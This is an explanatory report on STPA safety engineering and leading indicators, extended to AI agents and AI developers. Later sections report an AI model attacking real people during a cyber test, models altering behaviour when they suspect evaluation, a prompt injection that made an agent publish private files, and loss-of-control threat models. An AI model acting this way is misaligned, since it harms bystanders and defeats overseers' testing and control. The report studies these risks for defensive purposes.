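Leveson's main example is TCAS, a device in airliners that warns pilots about nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend if a collision threatens. Its designers assumed that commercial aircraft fly no faster than 600 knots, so two of them can approach each other at up to 1,200 knots. They also assumed that for 20 years there would be no more than 24 aircraft within five nautical miles, and that every aircraft would carry a working transponder, the radio device that TCAS detects. If one of these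 assumptions became false, TCAS could work as specified and still fail to prevent a collision.

Analysts can find many of these assumptions in the results of an STPA. In one loss scenario for TCAS, an instruction to climb or descend distracts a pilot during take-off. The designers therefore let pilots switch off the instructions and see only the warnings about nearby traffic. This control is safe only if pilots limit its use to take-off and final approaches to parallel runways, so analysts add that assumption to the list.

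Leveson describes four ways to deal with an assumption:

- **Shaping actions** help to keep it true. An interlock can force two events to happen in the right order, and a drying agent can keep out the moisture that would corrode a tank.
- **Hedging actions** prepare for its failure. Engineers imagine that the assumption has already failed and ask what they could do now to limit the harm.
- **Signposts** are foreseeable changes that trigger a planned response. Before a faster type of airliner enters service, for example, engineers would recalculate the limits in TCAS.
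- **Assumption checking** is for changes that nobody planned. Someone observes the system in operation and asks whether the assumption still holds, for instance by looking for flights on which the pilots left the TCAS instructions off.

The four categories overlap. Leveson lists an evacuation plan as a shaping action, although it prepares for a failure, and audits as hedging, although they check assumptions. For monitoring, it matters more that every important assumption is covered by at least one of the four than that each measure is in the right category.

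### Owners and planned responses

Each indicator should come with the assumption behind it, how and when someone will check it, and what they will do if the assumption has failed. Leveson illustrates this with the Independent Technical Authority, which NASA set up after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 to keep cost and schedule from influencing technical decisions about safety. If its reviews took too long, engineers might start to work around them, so the indicator is how long reviews take. Someone records the times, and a significant rise triggers an inquiry into the cause. Leveson doesn't say how large a rise is significant, so NASA would have to choose a threshold, preferably before the times began to rise.

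The 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, shows what can happen when nobody is responsible for checking an assumption. The safety of the airspace depended on having two air traffic controllers on duty and on airlines training pilots to follow TCAS if it contradicted a controller. For some time, the Swiss control centre had been operating at night with fewer than two controllers on duty, and the airline involved had long failed to train its pilots this way. Either lapse could have served as a warning, but apparently nobody had the job of checking the training, or whoever had it was not doing it.

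A completed check is useless if the result does not reach the people who need it. Years before the Challenger accident in 1986, engineers had disproved the assumption that the seals on the space shuttle's booster rockets would fail independently. According to Leveson, nobody updated the database to reflect this at the NASA centre where managers made the launch decision.

People also tend to explain away bad news that conflicts with their goals. If they agree on a response in advance, they have less room to argue about whether a warning is serious. Leveson suggests that an independent group may need to do the monitoring, because project managers are under pressure to keep costs down and meet deadlines.

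### Three broken assumptions at Bhopal

The Union Carbide plant at Bhopal stored methyl isocyanate, a toxic and reactive chemical that had to be kept cool. Leveson's account of the plant before the 1984 gas release includes three broken assumptions. The table adds an illustrative indicator, threshold and response for each, none of which comes from Leveson.

| Assumption | How it failed before the accident | Indicator and threshold | Planned response |
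|---|---|---|---|
| A refrigeration unit keeps the chemical cool | Staff switched the unit off, most likely to save money | Hours per day that the unit is off while a tank holds the chemical; more than zero | Restart the unit or empty the tank |
| No tank is more than half full | Staff did not follow this rule in the operating manual | Highest level in each tank each day; above 50 per cent | Stop production until the level is back below half |
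| An alarm gives early warning of rising temperature | Staff raised the temperature at which it would sound | Difference between the alarm's setting and the original design; any difference that head office has not approved | Restore the setting and find out who changed it and why |

The first and third failures were connected. Staff raised the alarm's setting to suit the higher temperature of the uncooled chemical, which removed the early warning. A manager who monitored safety by counting temperature alarms might have seen nothing unusual. The indicator has to compare the alarm's setting with the original design, because the new setting would look normal when compared with current practice.

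Instrument readings can be wrong. Gauges at Bhopal were often inaccurate or out of order. Staff could have checked each tank's gauge against records of how much they had put in and taken out. *A Systems Thinking Approach to Leading Indicators in the Petrochemical Industry* (Leveson, 2013) describes a later accident at Whiting, where a tank overflowed after an operator had closed its intake valve. The control board showed the valve as closed, the flow meter showed no flow, and the high-level alarm was not working.

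Better information might not have been enough. Two years before the release, auditors had reported that many safety devices were inoperable or inadequate, and Union Carbide did not make sure the plant fixed them. An accident at the plant the following year killed one person. The refrigeration had been switched off deliberately, so local managers would have learned nothing new from an indicator. An indicator could have helped only if the reading went to someone outside the plant with the authority and willingness to stop production at a plant that was already losing money.

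These three assumptions are also easy to pick out now that we know how the accident happened. In 1982 they would have been part of a long list, and plant staff would have had to choose which assumptions on it to monitor.

### NASA's 600 metrics

Just before the loss of Columbia, the shuttle programme was collecting 600 metrics a month. Leveson reports that none helped to predict the accident or showed that the programme was drifting towards higher risk. *A Systems Engineering Approach to Safety Performance Indicators and Accident Causality* (Thomas and Malmquist, 2018) uses the same example to criticise organisations that gather huge amounts of data in the hope that something useful will emerge. Leveson also criticises telling staff to watch for "weak signals", because there are always plenty that don't precede an accident.

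A large set of metrics also produces false alarms. With 600 readings a month, NASA would have had 7,200 a year. If 1 per cent of them looked alarming by chance, staff would have had 72 false alarms to investigate, and they could easily have dismissed a genuine warning as another false alarm.

Leveson and colleagues later used an early version of the assumption-based method on the Independent Technical Authority and listed 250 potential risks. Most did not need continual assessment because shaping and hedging actions could deal with them. If 50 did, checking each one monthly with the same error rate would produce six false alarms a year.

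Leveson says that some of the listed risks, such as waivers of safety requirements becoming routine, contributed to the loss of Columbia. But the analysts drew up the list after the accident, when its causes were well known, so this comparison does not test the two approaches. The accident is good evidence that NASA's 600 metrics were inadequate, but not that a list of assumptions written in 2002 would have included the right ones.

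### Whether an assumption could fail

Leveson includes an assumption on the list if it could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime. Leveson calls this *vulnerability* and prefers it to likelihood, partly because teams often dismiss hazards as unlikely before working out what could cause them. People also tend to rate an event as unlikely if they can't easily think of a way for it to happen, and they underestimate slow changes compared with dramatic ones. Their estimates are therefore least trustworthy for the gradual erosion that leading indicators are supposed to catch.

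Engineers designed the sea wall at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant to withstand the events they considered likely. Leveson accepts that this was reasonable but incomplete. A team that asked whether the sea *could* get past the wall would also have had to ask how the plant would keep its power if it flooded.

Almost any assumption could fail, so every assumption would seem to qualify for monitoring. Leveson proposes only two categories, possible and impossible, but allows people to treat some very implausible events as impossible, such as a meteorite hitting an aircraft, which has never happened and has not become more likely. This exception depends on a judgement about likelihood. Leveson concedes that plausibility can be seen as a proxy for likelihood, but replies that a yes-or-no answer leaves less room for error than a figure such as 3.5 in 10 million. A yes-or-no answer also contains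 less information, so if 240 out of 250 assumptions could plausibly fail, it does not help a manager decide which to check every day.

Leveson suggests giving priority to the assumptions linked to the most severe hazards. Severity is less helpful at a chemical plant, where dozens of assumptions may stand between workers and a fatal release. Staff can also check that a safety process is being carried out, instead of checking every assumption it protects.

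Engineers can also set priorities by how long the plant can tolerate a broken assumption. If failures are equally likely at any time, a check finds them, on average, after half the interval between checks. With a yearly audit, the refrigeration at Bhopal would have been off for about six months before anyone noticed, and with a daily check, for about half a day. Engineers can work out how quickly an uncooled tank becomes dangerous without knowing how likely someone is to switch off the cooling. When a hazard can develop within seconds, only software can check often enough. *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection* (2022) presents a procedure for designing software monitors from the results of an STPA.

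Likelihood still matters when there are too few staff to make all the checks. If the failure of either of two assumptions would be equally dangerous, the one that fails every month deserves more attention than the one that fails every ten years. Staff at a new plant may not be able to tell which is which, but each check adds to the record, and after a few years they will know which assumptions fail most often. Vulnerability is therefore a sensible rule for deciding which assumptions go on the list, and staff can use the plant's failure records to divide up the work later.

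### What field trials have found

Ioannis Dokas and colleagues tried a related method at a drinking water treatment plant. For each assumption or safety constraint, they specified what data would reveal a violation and what sensor could detect it. Leveson reports that they identified 43 warning signs, only six of which the plant was already using. Managers and staff considered 14 signs important enough to add to the plant's safety management system. The trial shows that the method can find signs that experienced staff had missed but consider useful, though it did not establish whether any of them would appear before a contamination.

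Braganza and Hirsch (2025), in *Introducing STAMP-Based Leading Indicators of Organizational Safety Risk to an Airline*, describe a project at their airline that began in July 2023. By January 2024 they had a dashboard based on four assumptions:

| Assumption | What the airline monitors |
|---|---|
| Existing safety constraints prevent incidents | Median risk score over 25 months |
| Employees are willing and able to report hazards | Reporting rate, engagement and a staff survey |
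| Executives know enough to make good safety decisions | Experience in the industry, time in each role and education |
| Staff carry out safety actions properly and on time | Completion as specified, and time taken compared with the target |

The airline's safety review board now discusses the dashboard at every meeting, and the dashboard has influenced the airline's strategic safety objectives. Braganza and Hirsch present only fictitious data, so outsiders cannot tell whether any indicator changed before an incident. Some of the measures are ambiguous. A fall in hazard reports could mean fewer hazards or that employees have stopped reporting them, which is presumably why the airline also surveys its staff. Executives' years of experience are easy to count but may not reflect how much they know about a new type of aircraft.

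Airlines collect far more data than they can analyse. In *Monitoring safety during airline operations*, Scarinci (2017) notes that they can record more than 1,000 parameters per flight. She uses the assumptions behind safety measures to choose which parameters to monitor. This method is particularly useful for assumptions about people, such as the assumption that pilots follow a procedure.

Silva Castilho's doctoral thesis *Active STPA* (2019), which Leveson supervised, extends the idea by updating the hazard analysis itself. Analysts take unusual events from flight data and voluntary staff reports, and check each one against the existing STPA for discrepancies. For example, the STPA may include the assumption that pilots abandon a landing if the approach is unstable. If flight data showed that they often continue, the analysts would ask why the assumption failed and whether any backup protection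 worked. They would then compare possible new defences, introduce the best one and update the STPA.

Active STPA is meant to identify potential causes of future accidents. *Integration of an Active STPA into Safety Management Systems* (2019) mentions new safety trends and a diagnosis of the organisation's safety culture and communication as results. These could be valuable to an airline, but they are not predictions confirmed by later incidents. In *Using Active STPA in Cybersecurity Data Analysis*, Kusumoto and Lahoz (2024) propose using the same procedure to protect aerospace research data. The inputs would include repeated failed log-ins and antivirus alerts from the same user's computer.

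Prediction is hard to test because a good warning can prevent the event it predicts. If the refrigeration indicator at Bhopal had led someone to restart the unit, there would have been no accident, and the warning might have looked like a false alarm. A fairer test would check whether the assumption had failed each time an indicator crossed its threshold, and would count the incidents that happened without warning. Leveson recommends investigating every such incident to find out whether the indicator was missing, unchecked or ignored. An airline that published these counts for several years would provide much better evidence than any of the trials so far.

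### Simulating how controls erode

Indicators show the current state of the controls, but managers may also want to know how quickly the controls could deteriorate. *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* (Leveson, 2004) combined STPA with *system dynamics*, a method for simulating change over time, to study the public water system in Ontario, Canada. Leveson aimed to capture the gradual drift towards danger that Rasmussen had described.

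A system dynamics model consists of stocks, flows and delays. A *stock* is a quantity that accumulates, such as overdue maintenance jobs. *Flows* add to the stock or reduce it, like new jobs coming in and finished jobs going out. *Delays* separate a change from its effects or from the moment when managers notice it. Stocks can also affect their own flows, which creates feedback loops.

Suppose a plant gets 100 new maintenance jobs a month and has a crew that can complete 100. To save money, managers cut the crew so that it can complete only 90. The backlog grows by ten jobs in the first month. But neglected equipment breaks down more often, so every 100 overdue jobs create five extra jobs a month. The backlog reaches 159 jobs after one year and 445 after two.

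If the managers then hire enough people after one year to complete 110 jobs a month, the larger crew gradually clears the backlog. If they wait two years, the overdue jobs are by then creating 22 extra jobs a month, and the backlog keeps growing even though the crew is larger than it was before the cut. Once 200 jobs are overdue, which happens after about 14 months, a crew of this size can no longer reduce the backlog. A manager could use 200 overdue jobs as the threshold for a leading indicator, or a lower number if hiring and training take months.

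Researchers call this kind of decline a capability trap. It appears in Braden Brower's 2025 MIT thesis on suicide and substance abuse among US Navy sailors whose ships are in long overhauls. In *Archetypes for Organisational Safety*, Marais and Leveson propose a set of such recurring patterns to help investigators explain accidents.

Dulac, Leveson and colleagues applied the method to NASA in *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*. They modelled the factors behind the Columbia accident and then analysed the risks of the new Independent Technical Authority. The financial and political pressures that had weakened the old safety organisation still existed, so the new one could erode too. In a Monte Carlo analysis, they ran the model many times with randomly varied settings and tracked the authority's effectiveness and credibility, and the level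 of risk, over time.

Such runs can help managers find the settings that matter most, but they don't give the probability that a safety organisation will succeed. If it stayed effective in 80 of 100 runs, its chance of success would not necessarily be 80 per cent, because the modellers chose the settings and how much to vary them. To estimate that probability, they would also need to calibrate the model by adjusting its values to match observed history. Plant staff can count overdue jobs and breakdowns, but there is no comparable record of an authority's credibility or a space programme's level of risk. The shuttle's two fatal accidents are too few to calibrate a model, and if a model was built to explain one of them, that accident is not an independent test of it.

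The maintenance example shows how much calibration can matter. Suppose 100 overdue jobs create only 2.5 extra jobs a month instead of five:

| Extra jobs per month for every 100 overdue | Overdue after one year | Overdue after two years | Point of no return | Time until the plant reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 159 | 445 | 200 | 14 months |
| 2.5 | 138 | 323 | 400 | 28 months |

After a year, the two versions differ by only 21 overdue jobs, which would be hard to distinguish from normal variation. But the managers have two months left to act in one version and 16 in the other.

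An uncalibrated model can still help managers choose what to monitor. In both versions, the backlog starts to grow in the first month, but after a year breakdowns have added only three to eight jobs to the usual 100. Managers who track overdue jobs would therefore get a much earlier warning than those who wait for breakdowns to increase, whichever version is more accurate.

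## Analysing products with learned components and AI agents

After the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, engineers could read its software and find where it had stored a false signal. Many products now contain a controller that nobody can inspect this way, because developers trained it instead of writing the rules it follows. The controller is a neural network, which may brake a car or manage someone's calendar. Developers give it examples, or reward it for good results in simulation, and an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers, often billions of them, until it performs well.

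### How the four steps change

The first step of STPA hardly changes when a product includes learned components or AI agents, because losses and hazards describe what happens to people. For example, a leaked medical appointment is the same loss whether a secretary or a language model manages the calendar.

The control structure is harder to draw, especially for an AI agent, which is a language model that can operate other software, such as an email program. Whatever these tools return goes into the same stream of text as the user's instructions. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) cites a case on the code-sharing site GitHub in which an outsider planted instructions that led an agent to read private files and publish them. An analyst would have drawn the planted text as feedback, but it worked as a command, so any source of text that an agent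 reads is a possible controller.

Analysts can identify unsafe control actions much as before, because these describe a command and its context, regardless of what produced the command. As *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out, an AI system may operate exactly as trained and still lead to hazards. A train's door controller has only four commands, but an agent's email can contain any text, so analysts have to include the content in the command, as in "sends an email that reveals a private appointment".

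Learned components change the search for loss scenarios more than any other step of the analysis. An analyst can look up whether a programmed door controller has an exception for emergencies, but a trained controller has no written rule to check. Its process model is also implicit, because a network's representation of the world is spread across its internal numbers rather than stored explicitly, as the lander's true-or-false value for each leg was.

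Language models write out some of their reasoning, but an incident in July 2026 shows that analysts can't fully trust it as a guide to the process model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. During the test, the model attacked real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid grounds for thinking so.

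Better feedback might not correct this, although it looks like an ordinary process model error. The model also attacked frequently in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Its answers and actions did not reflect a single consistent belief, so correcting the stated belief might not change the behaviour.

Updates cause a further difficulty. Engineers can compare two versions of a program line by line, but retraining can alter a network's behaviour in contexts that nobody meant to change. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* sorts changes in a running system by when engineers can show that they are safe:

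- Some changes do not affect safety functions.
- Some switch between settings that engineers have already shown to be safe in all conditions.
- Some switch to settings that are safe only in certain conditions, which the system must check first.
- Some lead to settings that nobody can list or show to be safe in advance, so the assessment has to take place during operation.

An agent that keeps learning from its users belongs in the last group. Developers can keep an agent out of that group by freezing the model between releases, but they then have to test every release. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies STPA to the most advanced AI models, includes the constraint that safeguards must always match or exceed the model's actual capabilities. A more capable release can violate that constraint even if the safeguards haven't changed.

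### Adding the training process

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 studies that applied STPA to systems with learned components, most often self-driving vehicles. Only two of the studies included the development process in their control loops. The others analysed the product in operation. This may show engineers that a network misreads a scene, but not that its training data lacked such scenes.

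Qi and colleagues' extension, DeepSTPA, treats developers as controllers. They demonstrate it on an emergency braking system that learns by trial and error in simulation. The developers design the simulated traffic and the reward function, which scores the system's actions. They then choose the training settings, test the result and install it in the car. Any of these steps can be unsafe. For example, if the reward function penalises collisions but not needless emergency stops, the car may learn to brake hard on an open road with a lorry close behind. Engineers who notice this can trace it back through the development stages to the reward function.

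DeepSTPA also treats the layers inside the network as components, which is less convincing. One of its unsafe control actions is an image-processing layer whose settings discard too much detail. This is a possible cause of the car failing to brake, so it belongs in the fourth step, and listing it in the third inflates the count of unsafe control actions. The resulting requirements are mostly standard practice in machine learning, such as more varied training data. The system Qi and colleagues describe already seems to use one of them, replaying past experience during training.

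The DeepSTPA paper concludes that DeepSTPA is more effective than STPA, but bases this on its authors' own ratings. They rate STPA's identification of hazards as partial and DeepSTPA's as comprehensive, though DeepSTPA takes more time and money. A larger diagram would almost inevitably score better on this scale. Analysts could already have covered the training of learned components with ordinary STPA, since Leveson's model has included design and development since 2004.

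More recently, *RL-STPA* (2026) has reinterpreted the steps of STPA for controllers that learn from rewards. Practitioners may need help with the more basic task of connecting controls on single components with hazards of the whole system. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Shalaleh Rismani and others, including Kroll and Smart, as evidence that people who build machine-learning products struggle to do this. For instance, a team may know how to filter its training data without knowing which hazard the filter should prevent.

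### From a loss to a rule

Doshi and colleagues make that connection explicit for an agent that manages a calendar. Whenever the user edits the calendar, the agent looks for conflicts and resolves them with three tools that list events, change events and send email. In their example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at noon, at the same time as a meeting with a colleague. The agent offers to move the meeting to three o'clock, and the user agrees. There is no attacker and every tool works, but the agent mentions the medical appointment in its email to colleagues.

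Doshi and colleagues start with the people the agent affects, turn what each of them values into a loss, and work down to rules that software can check:

| Stage | Privacy | Timely notice |
|---|---|---|
| Value | The user wants private matters to stay private | Other attendees want to hear about changes in time |
| Loss | Private information leaks | Attendees learn of a change too late |
| Requirement | Emails give only essential details of the event, and nothing private unless the user agrees | The agent promptly tells all other attendees about every change |
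| Rule | No email may contain data that its recipient is not allowed to see | Directly after each change, the agent must send one email to every attendee |

The privacy rule forbids giving a command in a hazardous context, and the notification rule forbids withholding a command or giving it late. Both rules refer only to labelled data and the order of tool calls, so ordinary software can check them without interpreting the email.

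In the proposed design, separate software intercepts each tool call before it takes effect. It blocks some calls, requires others, lets safe ones through and asks the user about the rest. Asking about every call would be simpler, but people who get too many requests stop paying attention to them.

The software also needs a way to identify private data. Agents often connect to tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol, under which labels marking data as private are optional. Doshi and colleagues would make them compulsory. By default, their privacy rule treats all details of an event as private to anyone not attending it. The software therefore does not have to work out that "Dr Chen, noon" is a medical appointment, which a language model checking the email might miss.

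The two rules can still conflict. Under the privacy rule, information derived from private data is also private. The meeting's new time depends on the time of the appointment, so a strict reading would forbid telling Bob to come at three, while the notification rule requires it. Thomas's procedure checks for situations like this, where giving a command and withholding it are both hazardous.

Designers could hide unrelated events from the agent before it writes the email, as Doshi and colleagues suggest. A stricter option is to forbid any email after the agent has listed the user's events, but this would also block the required notification whenever the agent had looked at the calendar first.

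Doshi and colleagues have checked their guarantee in a formal model but not in a working agent. They described the tools, messages and labels in a modelling language called Alloy, whose analyser tries every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The analyser quickly found sequences that leaked private data without the rules, but found none with the rules in place. The modelled agent could still reschedule events and notify people under those rules. For the modelled system, this is stronger evidence than a sample of test runs because it covers every sequence up to the fixed length. But a real tool may carry the wrong label, and the software to intercept the calls was still only planned.

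The approach is promising because keeping private data from an agent is a stronger control than instructing it not to reveal the data. An agent that never sees the appointment cannot mention it. An instruction resembles training and procedures, which Leveson ranks as the weakest controls. Doshi and colleagues limit their proposal to agents with a narrow task because it is difficult to write precise requirements for an agent that might do anything.

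### Why accuracy is not safety

Developers usually judge trained models by their accuracy on a benchmark or related measures such as the area under the curve (AUC). For a medical test, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Kroll and colleagues argue that a system that causes harm is unsafe, however high its AUC.

One example is a model that helped decide which patients in the United States received extra care. Its developers used the cost of past treatment as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients spend far less on health care than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Predicting costs more accurately would not have solved the problem.

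The calendar agent can show the same thing with invented numbers. Suppose two agents each resolve 1,000 conflicts, ten of which involve medical appointments:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 10 leaks | 50 inconvenient meeting times |
| Accuracy | 99% | 95% |
| Leaks when a medical appointment is involved | 10 out of 10 | 0 out of 10 |

Agent A is more accurate, but it leaks every medical appointment it handles. Accuracy weights all errors equally and pools harmless situations with hazardous ones. Accuracy still matters for safety in many products. For example, emergency brakes that fail to detect pedestrians are dangerous. Kroll and colleagues accept that components need to perform well, but they do not accept that this is enough.

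### The rate of an unsafe control action

The last row of the table measures something more useful, and STPA supplies what testers need to calculate it. Testers can repeatedly create the context that an unsafe control action specifies and count how often the controller does the wrong thing:

*p* = unsafe control actions / trials in the hazardous context

For the calendar agent, the command is an email that reveals details of a private event. It is hazardous if the recipient is not attending the event and the user has not agreed to share the details. These two conditions define four contexts, one of them hazardous. If testers spread 300 independent trials evenly over the four and see no leaks, only 75 trials test the hazardous context. By the rule of three, the leak rate there could still be as high as 4 per cent. If all 300 trials test that context and none leaks, the upper bound falls to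 about 1 per cent. Agent B's ten cases without a leak show only that its rate is probably below 26 per cent.

This rate falls when a safeguard works, unlike the number of unsafe control actions on a list. It is also on a ratio scale, so developers can use it to compare designs. Reliably distinguishing a leak rate of 2 per cent from one of 1 per cent would take about 2,300 trials of each design, which is feasible for software.

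Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. This is a rate of 21 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 10 to 36 per cent if the runs were independent. The rate applies to that cybersecurity task, with internet access on and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards off, and does not show how often the model would take such actions in ordinary use.

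To estimate harm, developers also need to know how often each context occurs. The expected number of unsafe control actions is

Σ *N* × *p*,

where *N* is the number of times a context occurs, *p* is the rate in that context, and the sum covers all hazardous contexts. If users of a popular calendar agent create the hazardous context 10,000 times a day, a bound of 1 per cent allows up to 100 leaks a day. Showing that there is at most one a day would take about 30,000 clean trials.

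The calculation no longer holds when an attacker chooses the context. An attack that succeeds 1 per cent of the time has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. Doshi and colleagues prefer fixed rules to probabilistic safeguards partly for this reason.

### Trials that differ from real use

A bound from 300 clean trials applies only to the context the testers created. The calendar agent might never reveal the appointment in an email but still write it into the description of the rescheduled meeting, where Bob can read it. Analysts who thought only of email would not test for this or write a rule against it.

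Even within one context, the trials may not resemble real cases. Suppose an agent leaks 0.1 per cent of appointments with obviously sensitive titles and 5 per cent of those with vague titles, such as a doctor's name. If 90 per cent of the test cases have obvious titles, the measured rate will be about 0.6 per cent. If 90 per cent of real appointments have vague titles, the actual rate will be about 4.5 per cent, nearly eight times as high. Testers could avoid this by sampling from real calendars, but they would need access to the data they are trying to protect.

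Repeated trials may also provide less evidence than the same number of independent trials. If testers run 30 different appointments ten times each, and the result depends only on the wording of the appointment, they have 30 independent trials instead of 300, and the bound is about 10 per cent.

### Models that suspect a test

A model may also behave differently because it suspects a test. AISI warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that in 96 per cent of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

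A model's suspicion that it is being tested is a problem for measurement only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic looked for signs of such changes in the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during its own audits. Its automated judge found that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43 per cent of the transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for the earlier Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how large the effect was, or whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

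A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) took a task designed to elicit cheating and added one line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The result is tentative because it comes from one task and one added line, which peralice picked from an earlier post as the most telling change.

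If suspicion has such an effect, "suspects a test" is another variable in the context, and testers may rarely observe the model when it does not suspect one. Suppose a model completes 300 trials without an unsafe control action but suspects a test in 96 per cent of them. The 12 trials without suspicion give an upper bound of 22 per cent on the rate of unsafe control actions, compared with 1 per cent for all 300.

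This calculation is pessimistic because a model that considers whether it is being tested may still behave normally, and it may also consider this in real use. But testers cannot be sure that this didn't happen in the 12 trials too, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in writing.

A model may also behave worse when it suspects it is being tested. Mythos 5 may have attacked people only because it took them for part of a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators still treat such behaviour as important evidence. This is sensible because the model's reasons for assuming a simulation were invalid, and the people in the original incident were real.

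Rules enforced by separate software are less vulnerable to this problem. A program that blocks an email does so whether or not the model infers that it is being tested, so testers can measure how well the block works. They would still not know whether the model looks for ways around the block only when it infers that it is unobserved.

### Open questions

Kroll and colleagues hold that a safety claim covers every foreseen state of a system and its environment, and that evidence can disprove it but never prove it. They treat keeping losses below a tolerable rate as risk management, a separate activity, so they would not call a low violation rate safety. By this standard, the nine runs in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions disprove a claim of safety, but 300 clean runs would not establish one. The rate is still useful, because developers deciding whether to release an agent need to know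 whether it leaks data once in ten cases or once in 10,000.

Kroll and colleagues recommend STAMP for AI but leave open whether its usefulness will carry over from other industries. They also ask whether its tools need to change for systems that developers specify through examples instead of procedures. At least the fourth step probably needs to change, because the process model is implicit and retraining has unpredictable effects.

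They also ask whether translating social and ethical harms into the language of safety engineering narrows them too much. In the calendar example, "private information leaks" is specific enough for software to check, but it leaves out much of what a person might mind about an employer's software reading their medical appointments, even if the software never reveals them.

Extra controls can also add risk by making a system more complex. For example, the software that intercepts the calendar agent's calls could fail or block an urgent message. Kroll and colleagues, following Leveson, think added controls can help if engineers derive them from an explicit model of the system and keep checking them against it.

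Their main warning is that people may mistake a system that passes a STAMP analysis for a safe one, and that this becomes more likely as the analysis becomes more detailed. An agent could have hundreds of constraints, each with a measured violation rate below 1 per cent, and still leak data through a channel missing from the diagram, which a reader of the results would not see. Developers could reduce this danger by publishing the contexts they knew about but did not test, though they cannot list the ones they never thought of.

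Testing is also of little use if nobody acts on bad results. Kroll and colleagues ask what purpose a voluntary benchmark or security audit serves when a company's leaders routinely release products that fail it.

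## Analysing AI developers and the case for numbers

A bad test result changes nothing unless someone at the company that ran the test reads it, has the authority to delay a release or stop an agent, and uses that authority in time. In STAMP, the developer's staff, its automated monitors and its regulators are all controllers, so analysts can apply STPA to the company as they would to a chemical plant.

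Researchers who study AI developers this way mostly worry about *loss of control*, and the definition they choose affects whether anyone can measure it. Barrett and colleagues quote two definitions in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (December 2025). The International AI Safety Report describes AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A company can test that ability by trying to shut a model down, but nobody can observe the outcome in the first definition until it has happened.

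In STAMP, every accident involves some loss of control, so Barrett and colleagues wrote prompts for what AI could make go wrong in each part of the control loop: the controller's rules, its process model, the controlled process, the sensors and actuators, and the delays between them. The prompts cover one simple loop in operation and do not yet fully address systems with several agents, AI that modifies its own training, or systems with no single controller, which include some of the most serious cases.

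### Coding agents inside the company

Carlucci and colleagues, in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, chose the narrower case of AI agents that write code inside the company that developed them. Such an agent can change the company's own software, perhaps including the tools for training and testing later models. They define control as lost when people can no longer constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

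The researchers had no access to internal records. They modelled a generic developer from existing laws and public documents, mainly safety frameworks and risk reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They then applied three methods, including STPA, to this model.

Another was Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), which checks a system that analysts know only from a description. They list each controller, its commands, what it controls and what feedback it gets, and then look for empty cells. The table for the generic developer has 21 rows, and it produced about 50 items that were missing, inconsistent or possibly inadequate. In four rows, the documents describe a command but do not say who gives it:

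- keeping the policy on what the agent may access up to date
- assessing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, and writing quarterly summaries
- pausing or restricting a model when confidence in it falls
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

Carlucci and colleagues stress that someone may be responsible for the risk assessments, summaries and incident reports even if public documents name no one. Outsiders might expect to find out who is responsible, because California law requires all three.

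They also report that the documents name someone who can expand a model's deployment but nobody who can reduce it. This seems overstated, because in another row of their table the executive in charge of safety has the authority to restrict deployment as well as authorise it. It remains unclear who can pause a model that is already in use.

The total of about 50 would be a poor score for comparing companies. An analyst would record an item if a company did not say how quickly its staff review alerts, but might also record one if the company said 30 minutes and that looked too slow, so a company could publish more without lowering its total. The count of four missing owners is more useful, because a company could fill each gap by naming a job title.

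### An error rate that nobody tracked

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) found similar gaps in a Dutch city's public register of algorithms. The researchers studied Avola, software that applies welfare rules and advises caseworkers on who qualifies for benefits. Eight people from the city administration, the ombudsman's office and civil society groups took part. Six of them annotated maps of the system, which the researchers combined and used in an STPA.

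The register emphasises that a caseworker makes the final decision. A participant pointed out that the register cannot show the conditions under which caseworkers decide, such as time pressure or having to justify going against the software's advice. If out-of-date records lead to bad advice and the caseworker accepts it, someone may lose benefits they are entitled to. That person can complain, but if staff handle each complaint separately, they may never notice a pattern or ask the developer to correct it.

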